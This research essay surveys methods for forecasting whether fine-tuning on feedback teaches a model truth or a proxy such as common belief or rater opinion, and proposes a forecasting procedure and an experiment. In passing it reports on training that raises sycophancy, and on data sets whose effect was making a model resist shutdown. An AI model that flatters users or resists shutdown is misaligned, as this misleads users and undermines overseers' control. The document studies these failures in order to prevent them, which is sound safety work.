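Random guessing from the list would be right 12.5% of the time. Ye and colleagues later found that all 64 data sets had at least one other effect from the list. When they also accepted those effects as correct answers, the researchers were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, but random guessing would be right in 50%. Much of the model's gain came from one answer, "resisting shutdown", which was true of two thirds of the data sets and which the model often gave when it missed the intended effect. Scores that count only the intended effect are probably a better measure of whether a reader understood the data.

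GPT-5.6 Sol did far better here than when Chen and colleagues asked it directly, but its task was easier because Ye and colleagues had told it that every data set had an effect, so it never had to decide whether there was one. In AlignmentForecastBench, the failure usually doesn't emerge, and a forecaster loses points for false alarms. But the search favored data sets that models find hard to read, so a reader might do better on data that hadn't been optimized to be hard to read.

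Even a perfect reader of the data would make some mistakes, because the effects are not fully stable. Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 data sets from a later, stricter version of the collection, and only 66% passed the same test for their intended effect again. Most of those that failed had weak effects originally. Effects often carried over to other models: 72% of the original data sets produced the intended effect in all five larger or different models tested. The figure was only 53% for the data sets that all three GPT-5.6 models had gotten wrong, so the effects that are hardest to predict from the data also seem to depend more on the model.

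### A rising trait is not a choice between concepts

Nearly all of these forecasts are about whether training will make an unwanted trait more common. In AlignmentForecastBench, a model that goes from being sycophantic 3% of the time to 6% can count as a failure, while one that is sycophantic 40% of the time both before and after training counts as a success. Neither result shows whether the model gives the true answer or the one the rater prefers when the two differ.

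The difference matters most when the feedback is clean. Suppose a developer wants a forecast for the six questions about Paris and spiders. A capable model already answers them correctly, so the projection difference for sycophancy would be close to zero, and an auditor would find no corrupting pattern in the data. Both methods would forecast no increase in sycophancy, and they could well be right. But neither measures whether the training would strengthen "say what is true" or "agree with the rater". The data in these studies, by contrast, usually contain a detectable pattern, such as open flattery or a faint statistical trace of a model with a preference for pandas.

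Chen and colleagues discarded any multiple-choice question on which any of three frontier models chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time, since they took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous. This filter is sensible for most failure modes, but for truthfulness it could remove exactly the questions a forecaster needs, such as those about misconceptions that even strong models tend to repeat.

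The data sets in AlignmentForecastBench also had only 1,000 examples each, and all of these studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a fixed list of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and the reward determines which become more likely. A forecaster could read the prompts and the preference data beforehand, but not the answers the model will learn from. As Shapira and colleagues' example of the charming answers showed, a few rare responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome, and they may not appear until training is under way.

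## How would a forecast for truthfulness training be made, and where could it fail?

The forecasters in AlignmentForecastBench estimate whether a failure will become more common. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of which concept a model will learn from truthfulness feedback, but a developer could attempt one with existing methods, in six steps:

1. List the proxies that the feedback might teach.
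2. Write test questions on which truth and each proxy give different answers.
3. Measure how easily the model could learn each concept.
4. Count how often the concepts disagree in the feedback, and which one the labels follow.
5. Turn the measurements into a probability.
6. Train the model and score the forecast.

As a running example, suppose a developer plans to fine-tune a chat model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions that human raters have answered. All the numbers in this example are invented.

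### Listing the proxies

The obvious proxies for truth are what most people believe, what these raters believe and what the user seems to think. The developer could add compliance with the prompt, based on the lie-detector tests, and length and formatting, based on the reward-model studies. The list will still be incomplete, and if the feedback teaches something that isn't on it, the developer will have measured the wrong concepts and may make a confident but wrong forecast.

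Searching the feedback text can add to the list. Movva and colleagues checked the features they had discovered against 5,000 comparisons in which annotators had explained their choices. In 60% of the comparisons, at least one active feature matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The search is useful, but it misses many of the reasons annotators give.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for unlisted proxies in a model's weights. Their method needs a trial run:

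1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them.
2. For each weight matrix, find the single pattern that accounts for most of the correction, and treat it as the suspected proxy.
3. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again while blocking changes along these patterns.

A varied task such as giving financial advice changes the weights in many directions, because mortgages and pensions require different knowledge. A political slant that runs through every example changes them in the same direction each time, so its effect adds up. With enough data, the match between the pattern and the proxy's true direction is at least about

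1 − 2m / (s√r),

where 1 is a perfect match, m is the strength of the task's overall push on the weights, s is the strength of the proxy's push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the proxy pushes five times as hard as the task and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9.

In one test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. On unrelated political topics, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 34% to 47%. When they blocked the suspicious patterns, it rose only to 40%. This is decent evidence that the patterns accounted for some of the political slant, even though the method was given no labels for it.

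The theorem assumes that the proxy is surprising, meaning that the pretrained model assigns a low probability to it going with the task. Truth and common belief go together in most pretraining text, so feedback that links them would be unsurprising, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. This matters less because any developer would list common belief as a possible proxy anyway. The method is more useful for proxies that nobody would think of. An unsurprising proxy that isn't on the developer's list could still be missed.

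The patterns are also unlabeled, so the developer has to work out what each one does, perhaps by comparing the model's answers with and without it, before writing test questions about it. Some proxies may remain unknown, so the developer should reserve some probability for them. The forecast might be 55% for truth, 30% for common belief and 15% for something else.

### Writing questions that separate truth from each proxy

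To test for common belief, the developer needs questions that most people get wrong, along with the correct answers. If truth and common belief differ on 2% of questions, finding 500 such questions at random would mean checking 25,000 answers. It would take less work to start from a reliable source that already supplies the answers, turn its facts into questions, and keep the ones most people get wrong. This method should also find mistakes less famous than the myth about bulls, which a model may have seen debunked many times.

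The user's opinion is easier to test because the developer can put it in the prompt. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, did this with science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They recorded the model's answer without any context, then added an invented user biography, such as one mentioning a doctorate in mathematics, and the answer this user believed was right. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie and paired it with a case in which the model kept its original answer. The paired prompts differed only in the answer the user preferred.

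These pairs test whether the model departs from its own earlier answer, which may be wrong. A developer forecasting truthfulness can use the same prompts but should grade the answers against the exam's answer key.

The test questions should also cover topics that don't appear in the feedback. Otherwise a model could do well by memorizing corrections to particular myths, and the developer would mistake this for a general preference for truth.

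### Measuring how easily the model could learn each concept

The developer now measures the code length of truth and of each proxy, as Lovering and colleagues did for rules of grammar. Labels for truth and labels for common belief are identical wherever the two agree, so measuring them separately uses up some of the questions from the previous step.

The results may depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They had probably learned something about wording. Probes from the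 middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

A long conversation can even reverse the measurement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, whether or not the prompt declared an "opposite day" and told the model to answer wrongly. They then gave the model a scripted conversation about chakras that ends with the assistant describing itself as a god. By the end, true answers about the subject of the conversation scored lower on this direction than false ones. Basic science questions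 were mostly unaffected, and a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness also change, depending on the persona the model has been told to adopt.

Truth therefore probably doesn't have a single level of extractability in a given model. But the forecaster only needs to know how easily the model could learn truth from this feedback, so the developer can measure how extractable truth and common belief are on the feedback's prompts, in every layer. If truth is easier to learn than common belief under every reasonable method of measurement, it hardly matters which method the developer uses, but if the order keeps changing with the method, the forecaster should give the measurement little weight.

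### Is truth one thing to measure?

Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these mostly worked on the other four. But the probes detected sycophantic lies little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the material together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on everything.

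The model therefore has a direction that covers all these kinds of truth, but probes trained on ordinary facts don't find it, and fine-tuning on ordinary facts might not either. A developer who measures how easily the model learns that Paris is in France could greatly overestimate how easily it will learn to contradict a user with a doctorate. The measurement should use the same kinds of questions as the final test. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a further complication, which is that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in the 16 models it examined.

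Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two directions, a and b. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, but the activations barely vary along most of them. Their version weights each dimension by how much the data vary:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose a is (1, 1) and b is (1, −1), so the two are perpendicular and their ordinary cosine is 0. If the activations have a variance of 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Two probes that look unrelated would then give similar scores to most texts.

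The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of material worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A forecaster could use the weighted similarity to check whether the feedback and the test involve the same kind of truth. The result also weakens the evidence from Sturgeon and colleagues that truth and the beliefs of a past era lay in almost perpendicular directions, because they used the ordinary cosine, which could miss a good deal of overlap.

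A concept that a probe can read may still have little influence on the model's answers. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of seven language models into components and looked for small sets that preserved a chosen property. They had to keep 83% of the components to preserve what a trained probe could decode, but only 7% to preserve the model's own predictions, with a loss of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy. These figures depend on how strongly the researchers penalized large sets, but the difference is big enough to suggest that much of the readable information has little effect on the model's predictions. This is another reason to measure code length by fine-tuning the whole model instead of relying on a frozen probe.

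### Counting disagreements in the feedback

Next, the developer compares the 10,000 labels with the truth and with common belief. The truth and common belief differ on 200 questions. Raters followed common belief on 160 of these and the truth on 40. For simplicity, suppose all the other labels match both.

To weigh these counts against extractability, suppose a learner selects the rule with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to represent the rule plus the number needed to transmit the labels to someone who has it. If the learner assigns a 1% probability to each label being wrong, a label that fits the rule takes −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits, to transmit, while one that doesn't takes −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. Each extra misfit adds about 6.6 bits to the total.

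| Rule | Labels that don't fit | Cost of the labels in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | 160 | 1,206 |
| Say what most people believe | 40 | 410 |
| Say what these raters would say | 0 | 145 |

Truth fails to fit 120 more labels than common belief does. At 6.63 bits per label, this gives common belief an advantage of about 800 bits. The learner will learn truth only if representing it takes at least 800 fewer bits than representing common belief. For truth to beat the raters' own views, representing it would have to take about 1,060 fewer bits than representing those views. If the learner's assumed label error rate were 5%, common belief's advantage over truth would shrink to about 510 bits.

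Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the problem worse. With 20,000 labels in the same proportions, belief would fit the labels better than truth by about 1,600 bits, while the number of bits needed to represent each rule would stay the same. Correcting mistaken labels would help quickly. If the developer checked the disputed questions and corrected 60 of the 160 mistaken labels, truth and belief would fit equally well, and the forecast would be whichever rule took fewer bits to represent. With all 160 corrected, truth would fit better by about 1,330 bits.

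Neural networks only loosely behave like this learner. The comparison has some theoretical support. According to *Patterning* (2026), when several solutions fit the training data equally well, Bayesian inference prefers the one with the lower local learning coefficient, roughly a measure of complexity. But gradient descent at best approximates Bayesian inference, and developers often stop it early. BERT kept relying on word overlap even though some of its training labels contradicted that rule. A network can also mix rules, for instance by following the truth about astronomy and common belief about health.

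The measured code length isn't quite the number of bits needed to represent a rule either, because it includes the mistakes the classifier makes while learning. Subtracting one measurement from another therefore isn't enough to decide which rule training will teach. The 800 bits are more useful as a rough indication of how strongly the labels favor belief, which is one of several inputs to the forecast.

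### Turning the measurements into a probability

If truth takes 400 fewer bits to represent than common belief, belief is still ahead by 400 bits overall. For an ideal learner of this kind, each bit doubles the odds, so the odds against truth would be about 10¹²⁰ to 1. Nobody should forecast odds that extreme, because the chance that the network doesn't behave like the ideal learner is vastly larger than 1 in 10¹²⁰ and should dominate the forecast.

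The developer therefore has to calibrate the forecast on past cases by checking how often the model still learned the intended concept when a proxy was ahead by about 400 bits. A logistic regression can estimate this if there are enough training runs, but for truthfulness there are hardly any. The closest data are Lovering and colleagues' 20 pairs of grammatical features.

Chen and colleagues built a forecaster for a different question, and it stopped improving much after about 1,000 training cases, which suggests how many a developer would need. Its probabilities were typically within about 5 percentage points of the observed frequencies, compared with 11 to 12 points for frontier models that forecast directly. A simple regression on a few signals can evidently give sensible probabilities, but someone has to do the training runs first.

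With too few cases, a forecaster can seem more accurate than it is. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used probe results from 25 language models to predict how accurate the models would be after fine-tuning. With three probe results per task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than with random features. But the researchers chose from 84 probe results and reported the best of about 95,000 possible sets of three for each task. Most of the 25 models were also deliberately damaged copies of a few originals. Some sets would probably have done well by luck, so a developer should test the chosen signals on models that weren't used to choose them.

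### When training changes what was measured

A measurement taken before training may be out of date by the end. Ying and colleagues tested how well probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies. In the Llama 3.3 70B family, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.74 and 0.59. Chat training had apparently moved the models' representations of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods.

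*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found very similar truth directions in the base, fine-tuned and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and probes trained on the base version worked about as well on the later ones. Both results could be right, since the direction for plain factual statements may survive training while its relation to sycophancy changes. This is only partly reassuring for a forecaster, because the forecast is about cases in which truth conflicts with something else.

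The largest changes in these studies came from training on false answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes on five models separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84 before fine-tuning on incorrect answers, and 0.16 to 0.28 higher afterward. Some of this increase may come from traces that the fine-tuning left in the activations, and according to the paper, the results can't show that any representation of honesty became stronger.

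Yang and Park measured how much such changes can harm a forecast. Their probe results from before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.32 with how well the 278 models generalized after ordinary fine-tuning, accounting for about 10% of the variation. When they penalized changes to the models' representations, the correlation rose to 0.64, accounting for about 41%.

A developer could use the same penalty to make training easier to predict, although too strong a penalty prevented even good models from generalizing. The developer could also repeat the measurement early in the training run and update the forecast. The warning would come later, but the developer could still stop the run before using most of the compute.

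### Random seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that can change the result even when the data and settings are the same. Developers control these choices with a number called a seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same instructions scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Even in this case, the most extreme in the paper, harmfulness rose substantially with every seed, so a forecast that it would rise would have been right each time.

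Random seeds matter more when the outcome is close. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The two best models always scored at least 31% on the test of generalization and the two worst at most 10%, but one model in between ranged from 9% to 31%. For a model like that, even a perfect understanding of the data and the representations might not support a forecast much better than 50%.

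Overall, the pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variation in this experiment and 74% in a larger sample. This helps forecasters because the pretrained model already exists when they make the forecast, so they can measure the effects of its seed, while the fine-tuning seed has not yet had any. But the relative influence of the two seeds may differ between tasks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement between models' predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed did.

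A developer can test whether the learned concept varies with the random seed by fine-tuning a smaller model with five or ten seeds. If the smaller model sometimes learns truth and sometimes common belief, the forecast for the larger one should be less confident.

### Reinforcement learning and scale

Most of the evidence for forecasting comes from supervised fine-tuning. The counts of 160 and 40 disputed labels would be less informative in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers. If the model rarely contradicts a popular myth, training will rarely reward it for doing so, however highly the reward model scores true answers.

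Results from supervised fine-tuning may not hold after later stages of training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes a 2026 study of models from the same pretraining run that differed only in the data used at its end. The models refused requests similarly after supervised fine-tuning but differently after identical post-training. They evidently differed in some way that had no visible effect until later.

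The best available method is to forecast in stages. The developer first forecasts whether the reward model will score truth above each proxy, then trains it to test that forecast. The formula from Shapira and colleagues then gives a forecast for the next stage. Because rare answers may appear only during training, long reinforcement-learning runs would need new forecasts along the way.

Scale raises a similar problem, since a developer would calibrate the forecast on small models and apply it to a large one. The evidence on scale is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues' forecaster did about as well when they held out the more capable models as when they split the models at random. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated, which should make measurements more stable.

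It is less clear whether seeds matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds. Late in pretraining, predictions became more alike again among the larger models but not among the smaller ones. But Yang and Park found a wider spread in a larger model. They fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-160M and ten of Pythia-410M on facts about invented people, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one. Both Pythia models are tiny by current standards. Also, similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar results after fine-tuning.

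### Scoring the forecast

After training, the developer asks the model the test questions and records whether it followed truth, a listed proxy or neither. One run is little evidence of the forecaster's skill, because either result could be luck. A forecast that gave truth a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the model follows truth and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over 20 such forecasts, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time in the long run would average 14 correct, but one who is right 50% of the time would still get 14 or more correct about 6% of the time. Around 100 forecasts would distinguish the two much more reliably.

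The comparison should include simple baseline forecasts. One baseline could predict the average rate at which models learned the intended concept in earlier runs, whatever the case. Another could use only the text of the feedback, with no measurements of the model. If the forecast does no better than these, measuring extractability has not improved the prediction.

The hardest obstacle is that developers most want forecasts for questions whose answers nobody can check. If no one knows the right answer, no one can tell whether the model gave it, so no one can score the forecast. Li and Cai's two worlds, which looked identical without correct labels, show that no method using only unlabelled data can solve this problem in general.

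The developer can score the forecast only on substitutes for the questions that nobody can check. Specialists can check some questions that the raters couldn't, a proof checker can verify some mathematical claims, and predictions about future events can be checked later. If forecasts are accurate on several kinds of substitute, the developer can reasonably put some trust in them on questions that nobody can check. But somebody can eventually check every substitute, and subjects that nobody can check may also be ones that nobody has written about accurately. Christiano had the same worry about his French experiment, and an accurate record on substitutes would reduce that worry but not remove it.

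### An experiment that today's models would allow

Developers could test the method now on models with freely available weights. Pythia is a convenient starting point because Yang and Park used two of its sizes, and each has ten public versions that differ only in their random seeds. The test should also include larger and newer models.

1. Choose ten models and ten proxies, including common belief, the user's stated view, a particular rater's mistakes, confident wording and answer length.
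2. For each proxy, write feedback in which truth and the proxy agree on nearly every question. Prepare five versions in which the share of disagreements that the labels resolve in favor of truth ranges from none to all.
3. Before any training on the feedback, measure the code length of truth and of the proxy on the same prompts. Take a label-free measure of salience as well.
4. Publish a probability for each case, along with the forecasts of the simple rivals.
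5. Fine-tune each model with four seeds, and test it on disputed questions about new topics.
6. Repeat some of the cases with reinforcement learning.

The researchers should also write the feedback in two different ways, because a forecaster calibrated on one style of artificial feedback could easily be learning about that style in particular. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined models that had been deliberately trained to have a particular behavior. When the training data for one such behavior was regenerated with a different procedure, interpretability methods consistently worked less well, and the ranking of the training methods changed.

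Ten models, ten proxies, five versions and two writing methods make 1,000 cases, about the number at which Chen and colleagues' forecaster stopped improving. Running each case with four seeds would take 4,000 fine-tuning runs, which is a lot, but Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 190,000 data sets in a single search. The forecaster should be fitted on the smaller models and some of the proxies, with the largest models and the remaining proxies kept for the final test.

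One part of the experiment should change extractability directly. For example, the researchers could state the rater's opinion in the prompt for half of the cases, which would make the proxy much easier to extract without changing the questions or labels. If the method works, the forecasts and the results should change in the same direction.

| What the researchers compare | Result in favor of the method | Result against it |
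|---|---|---|
| Different models trained on the same feedback | The measurements show which models will learn truth | A forecaster that reads only the feedback does as well |
| Proxies kept for the final test | The Brier score beats the average rate from earlier runs | The method works only for proxies used to fit it |
| Cases in which a proxy becomes easier to read | More models learn the proxy, as forecast | The forecasts change but the models don't, or the reverse |
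| Feedback written in two ways | The same measurements matter in both | The useful measurements change with the writing method |
| Small and large models | The same calibration works for both | Forecasts for large models are overconfident |

The results for common belief and the rater's mistakes should count for more than the average over all ten proxies. Length and confident wording are features of the text, similar to those in the grammar experiments, and a method that could forecast only such features would be of limited use for truthfulness. If the method failed only on reinforcement learning, that would be less damaging, because developers could still use it to choose feedback for supervised fine-tuning and reward models.
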